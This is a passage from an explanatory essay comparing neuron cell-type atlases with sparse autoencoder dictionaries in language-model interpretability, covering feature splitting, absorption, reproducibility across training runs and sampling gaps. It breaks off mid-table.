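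Some of this growth comes from wider sampling, since the study with six types covered only the visual cortex and the one with 73 covered the whole brain. In the isocortex, the main part of the cortex, the latest increase was only from 31 types to 38. The number of supertypes there rose only from 10 to 11, plus one that the newer atlas places in a different subclass. The supertypes also match fairly well 13 types that other researchers defined by combining gene expression with shape and electrical behaviour. Agmon and Barth conclude that the supertype is the lowest useful level.

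Agmon and Barth's argument is partly practical. Someone who records from 100 of these neurons in the isocortex has about ten for each supertype but fewer than three for each of the 38 clusters, which is too few to learn much about any of them. They also suspect that the finest clusters reflect a neuron's depth in the cortex or its recent activity. They compare these clusters to leaf shapes, which can vary within a plant species, for example between sun and shade, so botanists rely on flowers to classify plants. They point out that nobody has reported functional differences between the finest clusters, but this is limited evidence because, as they also say, researchers lack the genetic tools to target most of these groups and look for such differences.

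The best argument for splitting is that it keeps older studies usable when types are revised. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, a wiring map of part of the fruit fly's brain, split neurons into separate types whenever it was unclear whether they belonged together. If two types turn out to be one, researchers can merge the names and reinterpret the older studies, but if one type turns out to be two, they can't tell which of them those studies measured. This is a good reason to record fine divisions, but the divisions may not be real, so a count based on this policy will tend to be too high.

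Zeng, a senior member of the mouse atlas team, took a position between the two camps in a 2022 review, writing that researchers can in theory subdivide clusters without end and that a hierarchy describes the biology better than an exact number. On this view, evidence about cells' shape, connections and function should decide how far down the hierarchy the real types go.

However, the number of clusters in the mouse atlas should eventually level off as cells are added, if the threshold for separating clusters stays the same. More cells make it easier for a difference between two groups to reach statistical significance, but the atlas's rule also requires at least eight genes with large differences, and more cells do not make small differences large. The number at which the clusters level off depends on the threshold.

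Adding other kinds of evidence can lower the count. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* lists 90 types of neuron based on gene expression, but only 56 after the researchers added data on chemical marks on DNA and how tightly cells pack it. The added data distinguish types less finely than gene expression does, so the lower count does not prove that 34 of the divisions were false. The best-supported total is for the mouse retina, where Zeng reports that separate studies of anatomy, function and gene expression all found about 130 types of neuron, but no such agreement exists for the whole brain.

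Many atlases group cells at several levels of detail, which avoids the dispute over how many types there are. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* divides about 433,000 cells into 4, 13, 52, 156 or 452 clusters, and users can pick the level that suits them.

### Feature splitting

Researchers often set a dictionary's size by a rule of thumb. For instance, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives each dictionary four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that a size chosen this way is not an estimate of how many features the model has.

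How the entries change as the dictionary gets bigger can count as a finding. Bricken and colleagues followed the latents for base64, a way of writing any computer file as a string made up mostly of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting.

Two of the three latents were easy to explain, since one responded more to letters and the other to digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token. Two digits in a row usually form a single token, so a token with one digit is unlikely to be followed by a token that starts with another. The third latent was puzzling until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Splitting had revealed that the model distinguished base64 versions of readable text from other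 base64 strings, which the researchers had not expected.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would be very similar to one another, and a small dictionary would summarize each group of them with one latent. If so, the choice of size matters less than it seems, because small dictionaries describe the same features in less detail. However, they noticed that the latents did not form a neat tree as the dictionary grew, since some merged as well as split.

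The conjecture implies that splitting should stop at some point. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of this problem mathematically. If the dictionary is wide enough, one optimal solution resembles the extreme case that Gao and colleagues described, with a separate entry for every data point. Fewer entries are enough if several points lie in the same direction from the fixed list *b*, or if some points are so close to *b* that the sparsity penalty outweighs the benefit of giving them an entry. The stopping point therefore depends on the data and the penalty, and may differ from the number of features the model uses.

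An experiment on a small network in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gave a more hopeful result. The paper compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The researchers trained dictionaries with 32 to 1,024 latents on an artificial task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the number of features they measured levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With a weak penalty it kept growing, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. The researchers could recognize the right plateau because they knew the task, but nobody knows which penalty gives the right plateau in a language model.

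### Novel latents and composed latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of true features more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down into smaller ones). They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and also used two dictionaries for Gemma 2.

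The first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Novel latents improve the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of activations, so they must carry information it lacked. Reconstruction latents make the reconstruction worse when added, because the dictionary then represents the same thing twice, but they can replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

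Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2, they treated a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary's reconstructions were especially poor where that phrase occurred.

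The researchers could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping in reconstruction latents, and each kind of step improved the reconstruction on average. So the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the larger ones did more than divide the same features more finely. The error kept falling as the dictionaries grew, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.46 with 12,288 and 1.14 with 98,304. The gains from each doubling shrank, but there was no clear size at which the dictionary was complete.

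Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the larger dictionary. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 basic latents would become 100 composed ones without adding any information about what the network represents.

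Cell atlases can have the same problem. If three types of neuron can each be in three states, an atlas whose clusters separate both type and state will have nine clusters. It needs all nine if it gives each cell a single label. A dictionary could instead use six entries, one for each type and one for each state, but its training objective discourages this.

To see whether real latents are combinations of simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents. It described each of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary using about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and one for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones,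 operating systems and Californian cities.

Given descriptions of the meta-latents for one latent, a language model picked that latent's description out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary, which supports the idea that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain.

These results are strong evidence that latents are not atomic, but they do not establish what the atomic units are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. It was also trained to be sparse, so its meta-latents could be combinations too. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

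### Feature absorption

A latent can also fail to activate on some inputs that fit its apparent meaning, while a narrower latent activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and study it with spelling, because the first letter of a word is easy to check. In one dictionary for Gemma 2, latent 6,510 appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short". Latent 1,085 was active on "short" in its various forms.

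The model still had information about how "short" is spelled. The direction of latent 1,085 included a small "starts with S" component, and because the latent was very active, that component was about as strong as the one latent 6,510 normally supplied. Switching off latent 1,085 affected the model's spelling of the word much more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed its "starts with S" component, switching it off made little difference.

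Sparsity explains why this happens. The word "short" always starts with S, so separate latents for the word and its first letter would always be active together on it. Training can reduce the number of active latents by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and keeping the general S latent inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first feature's latent was inactive whenever the second feature was present.

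Recovery can fail for other reasons when there are more features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with 256 known features. None recovered all the features, and only 44 runs closely matched even one.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place.

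In a cell taxonomy, a cell that belongs to a narrow cluster also belongs to the supertype, subclass and class above it. But in a sparse-autoencoder dictionary, a latent that looks like a general category can leave out members for which the dictionary has a more specific latent. Someone who uses the general latent to count words starting with S, or to detect deception, will miss those cases.

### Nested dictionaries

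Matryoshka autoencoders, which McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma Scope 2, are an attempt to keep general latents intact. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2, with smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents nested inside it. Apart from the extra term for dead latents, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

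*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*₁‖² + ‖*x* − *x̂*₂‖² + … + ‖*x* − *x̂*₅‖²

where *x̂*₁ uses only the smallest group of latents and *x̂*₅ uses all of them. The researchers limit the number of active latents separately.

Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for "short", and the smallest group has a latent only for "starts with S". If this general latent is inactive on the word, the smallest group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent is active, the squared error is 1. Absorption would still let the full dictionary use one fewer active latent, but it would now increase the smallest group's error.

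Bussmann and colleagues compared this with a standard autoencoder of the same size when both used an average of 40 latents per token:

| | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the spelling test | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested version also isolated individual concepts better. It took about 50% longer to train, and its latents were about as easy to interpret as the standard version's. On most measures, nested dictionaries improved or stayed the same as they grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, while other designs often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues take this as evidence that absorption is a side effect of the training objective rather than an unavoidable limit.

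The spelling results are impressive, but first letters form an unusually tidy hierarchy. The study's other tests covered professions, sentiment and programming languages but did not measure absorption directly. *Tree SAE* (2026), a later attempt to learn hierarchies, uses the same spelling test to measure absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

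A nested dictionary is less hierarchical than a cell taxonomy. It has levels, but it doesn't assign narrow latents to broad ones, so researchers have to work out the connections afterwards. They also fix the number of latents at each level in advance, whereas the mouse team could look at the data before settling on 338 subclasses.

### Is there a right size?

One proposal for choosing the size uses the principle that the best description is the shortest one. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending an activation to a friend who has the same dictionary. For each active latent, the message has to specify which one it is and how strong it is. With *k* active latents, *m* latents in the dictionary and *B* bits for each strength, the length is at most about

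*k*(*B* + log₂ *m*).

With a GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 latents, encoding an activation with 65 active latents takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits, where each active latent needs 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 to identify it. Sending the original 768 numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so it shortens the message only if the number of active latents falls from 65 to 62 or fewer at the same accuracy. If sparsity were the only criterion, any reduction in that number would make the larger dictionary better.

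Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Their formula gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006 bits. (They report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them.) The ordinary dictionary still needs fewer bits, but the difference is much smaller than they suggest, and the ordinary dictionary has the advantage of reproducing the activations only approximately. However, the calculation leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, and that number would be enormous for the larger dictionary.

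The same principle gives a rule for splitting. Suppose that two features, A and B, are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version is always sparser, but whether its messages are shorter depends on how often A and B occur together:

| A and B occur together | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
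| 1% of the time (independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8% of the time (strongly linked) | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

The rule rejects a combined latent when the features are independent and accepts it when they usually occur together, which seems sensible, but it does not always work this well. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, the same method of counting gives 5.5 bits for the six basic latents and 4.5 for the nine composed ones. It favours the composed list even though colour and shape are independent, because it encodes each latent separately and does not account for a shape having only one colour.

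The researchers tried their method on images of handwritten digits. Dictionaries that used many latents at once learned small fragments, and very sparse ones learned whole digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents resembled pen strokes. But the best size still depends on how accurate the reconstruction has to be, which researchers choose.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. *Med-SegLens* (2026) trained dictionaries for a medical imaging model with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. It chose the middle size because the smallest gave broad, less interpretable latents, while the largest split features and had many dead latents. Agmon and Barth similarly recommend supertypes for experiments on neurons.

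A neuroscientist who later needs more detail can look up which clusters belong to a supertype, but someone who switches to a larger dictionary gets a new list and has to relate it to the old one by a method such as stitching. Choosing by task also requires a task with a measurable result, so it doesn't help with Olah's hope of a complete list of features.

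## Whether the same list is found twice

Even with the splitting rule or the dictionary size fixed, a second attempt might produce a different list. Researchers can check this by analysing the same data again, collecting new data of the same kind, or testing whether a different kind of measurement gives the same groups. Agreement between different kinds of measurement is usually the best evidence, because they are unlikely to share the same errors.

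| Test | Cell types | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, analysed again | Assign or cluster the same cells again | Retrain the autoencoder on the same activations |
| New data of the same kind | Sequence other animals or species | Use other text or another model |
| A different measurement | Record the cells' shape and electrical behaviour | Measure the latents' effects on the model's output |

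### Assigning the same cells again

Most users of an atlas sequence some cells and use software to assign each one to an existing type, rather than building their own clusters. The Allen Institute's *Human Basal Ganglia Mapping Evaluation* tests how well this works by assigning the cells in the basal ganglia atlas to the atlas's own groups. The Allen Institute's *Macaque Basal Ganglia* does the same for macaques.

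Both use the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. Suppose that a cluster has 100 cells and the software assigns 120 cells to it, 66 of them correctly. It has found 66% of the cluster's cells, and 55% of its assignments are right. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two numbers, 0.60. A perfect score is 1. These are the results for one of the two assignment methods that the institute tried:

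| Level | Human | Macaque |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Class | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Subclass | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Group | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Cluster | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The other method did about equally well at the upper levels and slightly worse for clusters. Scores are much higher for groups than for clusters, so most cells placed in the wrong cluster are probably still in the right group.

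The Allen Institute says some clusters are hard to recognize in new data because their borders cut through a gradient or because they have no distinctive marker genes. In a gradient, a little measurement noise can move a cell across a border. These scores are also a best case, since the software was tested on the same cells used to define the clusters. Scores would probably be lower for cells from another laboratory.

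### When three measurements must agree

Neuroscientists tried to agree on types of inhibitory neuron in the cortex well before they could sequence single cells. A 2005 convention proposed common names, but laboratories often gave the same name to neurons with different shapes, according to the review *Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification*.

Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells*, compared the older criteria of shape and electrical behaviour with the newer one of gene expression on the same neurons. Earlier work had sorted inhibitory neurons in the mouse visual cortex into 60 types by gene expression and 26 by shape and electrical behaviour. The researchers used Patch-seq to record the electrical behaviour and gene expression of 4,270 of these neurons, and reconstructed the shapes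 of 517 of them.

They assigned each neuron to one of the 60 gene-expression types and separately clustered the 517 reconstructed neurons by shape and electrical behaviour alone. The two classifications agreed well at the level of subclasses, with neurons from different subclasses mostly falling into different clusters. But individual types rarely matched clusters one to one, because most types were spread over several clusters and most clusters contained several types.

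Gouwens and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that were consistent across all the measurements. They listed every combination of a gene-expression type and a shape-and-electricity cluster that occurred in their data. They linked two combinations if the software could easily have assigned neurons from one to the other, then merged those with strong links. This left 28 types, down from the original 60.

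The other 32 divisions may still be real. The researchers had fewer than nine reconstructed neurons per gene-expression type on average, and one of the 28 final types has only three. Most pairs of gene-expression types also differed significantly in their average electrical behaviour. Many of the finer types therefore seem to reflect real differences, but they overlap too much to identify a single neuron's type reliably.

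Predictions from electrical behaviour show that the overlap begins below the level of subclass. Software identified a neuron's subclass more than 90% of the time but its gene-expression type only about 61% of the time, and adding the neuron's shape raised this to just 62%. It identified the merged types about 78% of the time. Some of that improvement comes from the merging itself, because the software had 22 merged types to choose from instead of 38 gene-expression types, and the researchers had merged the combinations that were easiest to confuse.

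The motor cortex study by Scala and colleagues is an independent check that used different neurons from another part of the cortex. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* reports that these neurons covered 77 gene-expression types. Scala and colleagues, too, found clear differences between families and blurred ones within them.

### Other animals and other species

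A good way to test a whole atlas is for a second laboratory to build its own. This has happened once for the mouse brain, and the Allen Institute's *Consensus Whole Mouse Brain integrated taxonomy* combines the two atlases. Each has a little over 5,000 clusters, but most of the boundaries between clusters could still differ. The atlases look less alike at the top level, where one has about twice as many classes as the other. Counting the clusters that have a clear counterpart in the other atlas would measure agreement better than comparing the totals.

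Comparisons between species are harder to pass. Zeng argues that cell types are products of evolution whose identities are encoded in the genome, so related species should share many of them. If a cluster came from a passing state in a few mice, or from a mistake in one experiment, there would be little reason for it to reappear in a monkey. (A mistake that laboratories make with every species could reappear, though.)

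Zeng also notes that researchers can often match types between species only at a fairly coarse level. In the basal ganglia, the consensus across primates goes no finer than the group level, which is much coarser than each species' own clusters, and the mapping scores fall sharply just below that level. This is some evidence that the atlas is reliable only down to the group level, but it is weakened by the fact that researchers designed the groups partly to match across species.

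A cluster with no counterpart in another species may reflect a real difference between the species rather than an error. The Allen Institute's *Human-Mammalian Brain* documentation describes both conserved and species-specific types in the same taxonomy.

### Training the same dictionary twice

A sparse autoencoder always gives the same latents for the same activation, so it would get a perfect score on a test like the Allen Institute's. But a second training run might produce a different dictionary, because training starts from random directions, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the seed, training their autoencoders on the same activations from the same model in the same order.

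Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. For example, suppose that dictionaries A and B have three latents each and that their decoder directions have these similarities:

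| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A1 and A2 are both most similar to B1, but only one of them can be paired with it. The best set of pairs is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with an average similarity of 0.70.

Paulo and Belrose then repeated the matching with the encoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. If the encoder similarities for the three pairs are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35, only A1 counts as shared. The overlap is 33%, even though the average decoder similarity is 0.70.

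A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched latents can still differ noticeably. But matches this good hardly ever occur by chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly unrelated.

The overlap was 42% for two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

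The overlap depended on several choices:

- Larger dictionaries had less overlap.
- Allowing more latents to be active at once also reduced it.
- Longer training increased it.
- ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity.

Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of latents recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU.

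Many of the unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but some were easy. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description predicted which passages activated the latent with about 87% accuracy, yet the most similar latent in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some latents that would have been easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not an exhaustive or universal list of features.

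Some apparent agreement between dictionaries may come from a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every Gemma Scope dictionary used the same seed, which may have made latents from neighbouring layers easier to match. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 after retraining, with over 99.5% of latents best matched by the latent at the same position in the other dictionary. Positions are arbitrary, so two dictionaries that started from unrelated directions would be very unlikely to match this way. The runs probably started from a common dictionary, so the result is weak evidence about what independent runs would find.

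### How much agreement is possible

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) responded in *Position* to an earlier version of Paulo and Belrose's study, arguing that researchers should routinely measure consistency and that pessimism about it was premature. Their own TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80 between runs.

Much of the gap between that figure and the 42% overlap comes from how each was measured. As in the example with three latents, poor matches still count partly toward an average, and Song and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. They also used dictionaries half the size and, for each design, reported the settings that gave the most consistent results. Even so, 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which suggests that careful training helps.

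Song and colleagues found TopK and a close variant most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK. Differences in models, settings and measures could all explain the disagreement. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the stability of TopK latents can depend heavily on how many are active at a time. About 64% were stable across seeds with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

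Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. A dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if it perfectly reconstructs a sufficiently varied set of activations with a fixed number of active latents, and if different combinations of latents never give the same result. However, no dictionary for a real language model reconstructs activations perfectly. The amount of data the theorem requires also grows very quickly with the size of the dictionary. For 16 latents with three active at a time, it requires 940,800 activations, although in an experiment with a dictionary of that size, 50,000 were enough for TopK to recover the true features almost perfectly.

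Their artificial data also show that two runs can disagree without either being wrong. When a dictionary had twice as many latents as there were true features, its latents matched the true features very well (0.95), but two runs matched each other less well (0.77). Several latents could represent the same feature, and each run had its own set of near-duplicates. When the dictionary had only a tenth as many latents as features, both scores were lower, at 0.75 for the match to true features and 0.60 for the match between runs.

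### Which latents come back

Common latents recur more reliably than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents, which were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common. This is a problem for anyone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations and calculated how often each latent had a counterpart in another run, again with a threshold of 0.7. The average was about 75%, but most latents had a counterpart in either nearly every other run or almost none.

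The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their descriptions mentioned a substring, or part of a word, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to offset their less frequent activity.

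This comes closest to a check with a different measurement, because the matching used only the latents' directions, not their effects on predictions. It is much less thorough than the Patch-seq study. A closer equivalent would group latents by their effects alone and check whether the same groups appeared.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs lay in roughly the same region of activation space, even though their directions differed. For example, if one dictionary covers a circle with three latents 120 degrees apart, a second could use the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees and reconstruct the circle equally well. Each latent in the second dictionary would be 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the first, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the overlap would be zero.

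The same thing happens with clusters that divide a gradient of cells, since two analyses can find the same gradient but divide it in different places. The evidence for latents is fairly loose, though. The shared region covered about 60% of the dimensions of the whole space, far more than a plane would, which leaves a lot of room for real disagreement.

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers had suspected that training creates them by accident. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions of these latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If training were the cause, new latents of this kind should still have appeared, but few did. These latents therefore seem to reflect something in the model's activations.

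### Making dictionaries more consistent

One remedy is to limit the directions that a latent can take. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which ties the dictionary to the data. In its experiments on vision models, even small changes to the data could change an ordinary dictionary substantially, so dictionaries can vary with the data sample as well as the random seed. Older dictionary-learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well.

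Another remedy is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the latents that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But the extra training made some latents less stable, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

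Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute part of the problem to the encoder, which has to estimate all the strengths in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, instead searches for the best strengths for each activation before every update to the dictionary. Across two vision models and two small language models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six other designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. ConSDL improved more on how consistently latents were active, by 13.3% over the best alternative. It takes more computing, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

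Their experiments also show that a consistency score can be misleading, because a dictionary can score high while containing thousands of near-duplicates. A simpler version of ConSDL scored 0.84 on the vision model CLIP, while the full version scored 0.78. But about 9,300 of the simpler version's 12,288 latents were near-duplicates, compared with one in the full version.

Choi and colleagues found that, in artificial data, agreement across runs correlated strongly (0.90) with recovery of the true features. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning in real models, where nobody knows the true features. But runs can agree and still share an error, such as learning one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

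### Matching latents across models

Comparing two language models resembles comparing two species. If both models have latents for the same things, those latents are less likely to be peculiarities of one model. Researchers can run the same text through both models and look for latents that are active on the same tokens, or compare how the latents in each dictionary are arranged relative to one another. They can't compare the latents' directions directly, because the two models' activations have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions.

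*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes between matching individual latents, groups of latents and whole dictionaries. These approaches can give different answers. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues showing that the spaces spanned by latents are similar even in different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite another study that identified corresponding latents in models with different architectures. So there is some evidence that features are universal, but it is stronger for their overall arrangement than for a common list of entries. Two dictionaries for the same model may share fewer than half their latents, so a complete one-to-one match between models would be surprising.

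Some researchers avoid the matching problem by training one dictionary for several models. Crosscoders can be trained this way, and the title of *SharedSAE* (2026) describes the same approach. However, this method imposes a common list from the start.

Even a real match between latents may occur either because the models learned the same features or because both models processed similar text.

### A control with untrained networks

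Random networks help separate these explanations because they have learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had already tried this with a one-layer model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* extends the test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose learned weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread.

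A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent. It then saw passages with some tokens highlighted and judged, using only the description, whether the highlights were correct. Scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smaller ones.

Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token, such as "file", a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the high scores in the other conditions depend on each token having a consistent vector. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same token in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can detect the pattern. Since most words are rare, the resulting latents are sparse and easy to describe.

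The control therefore shows that clear descriptions and good reconstructions, even together, are not evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. The latents of trained models may still be meaningful. In later layers they responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties, while the latents of random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The researchers also cite a study of chess-playing networks, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork doesn't correspond to a single rare token.

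The random-network control matters for tests of consistency, though it does not undermine experiments that test a latent by changing it. Latents that respond to single tokens could recur in every run on a random network too, so agreement between seeds is more informative if researchers also measure it on a randomized copy of the model.

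## What each list leaves out

A list can be incomplete for three reasons. Its makers may never have sampled something, they may have sampled it but failed to distinguish it from similar things, or their method may be unable to represent it. More data fills the sampling gaps and often helps to distinguish similar things, but it can't add what the method is unable to represent.

### Cells lost before sequencing

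The mouse atlas is weakest in the midbrain and hindbrain. Tissue there contains a lot of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. This makes the tissue hard to take apart without damaging the cells, and large neurons break most easily. Yao and colleagues think they lost a disproportionate share of the large motor neurons in these regions and of Purkinje cells, the big output neurons of the cerebellum.

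Quality filters can make such losses worse. After the first round of clustering, the team had very few Purkinje cells, in two clusters. One cluster had far fewer detected genes, so a later filter discarded it as low quality. The final atlas includes 346 Purkinje cell nuclei from the team's separate nucleus data. Purkinje cells are well known, so their scarcity was easy to notice, but a fragile type that nobody had described could be lost unnoticed. Gaps in the images of intact brain can reveal some missing types, but the team chose the imaged genes to distinguish clusters it already had, so an unknown type could be mistaken for a similar known one.

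Coverage was also uneven. The team used only the newer of its two sequencing kits on the striatum, pons, medulla and cerebellum. The midbrain and hindbrain have the most types but the least data on each. In the filtered data, their glutamate neurons, counted with the dopamine and serotonin neurons there, average about 126 cells per cluster, compared with about 2,900 for the glutamate neurons of the cortex and related structures.

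All 317 mice had the genetic background of one laboratory strain, C57BL/6J, and were 50 to 71 days old. The atlas would therefore miss cell types that exist only during development, in old age or in other strains. Differences between individual mice are a smaller worry, since half of the clusters contain cells from 14 or more mice.

A second atlas fills some of these gaps. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) describes the Broad Institute's atlas, which used nuclei throughout and so avoided the problem of fragile cell bodies. But the mice were 56 days old and also C57BL/6J, so the two atlases could agree perfectly and still have the same gaps.

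### One cell in a million

Suppose that a type makes up one cell in a million. A mouse brain has about 140 million cells, so it would contain about 140 of this type. The atlas has 4.0 million sequenced cells that passed the filters, and if they were a random sample, about four would belong to the type. The chance of having none is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^4,000,000 ≈ *e*⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018,

so the data almost certainly (98%) include at least one. But a cluster needs at least 4 cells from the v3 kit or 10 from the v2 kit. The 4.0 million cells consist of 2.34 million from v3 and 1.70 million from v2, so the expected numbers are only 2.3 and 1.7. The chance of reaching either minimum is about 21%:

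| Frequency of the type | Cells in one brain | Expected in the data | Chance of at least one | Chance of enough for a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
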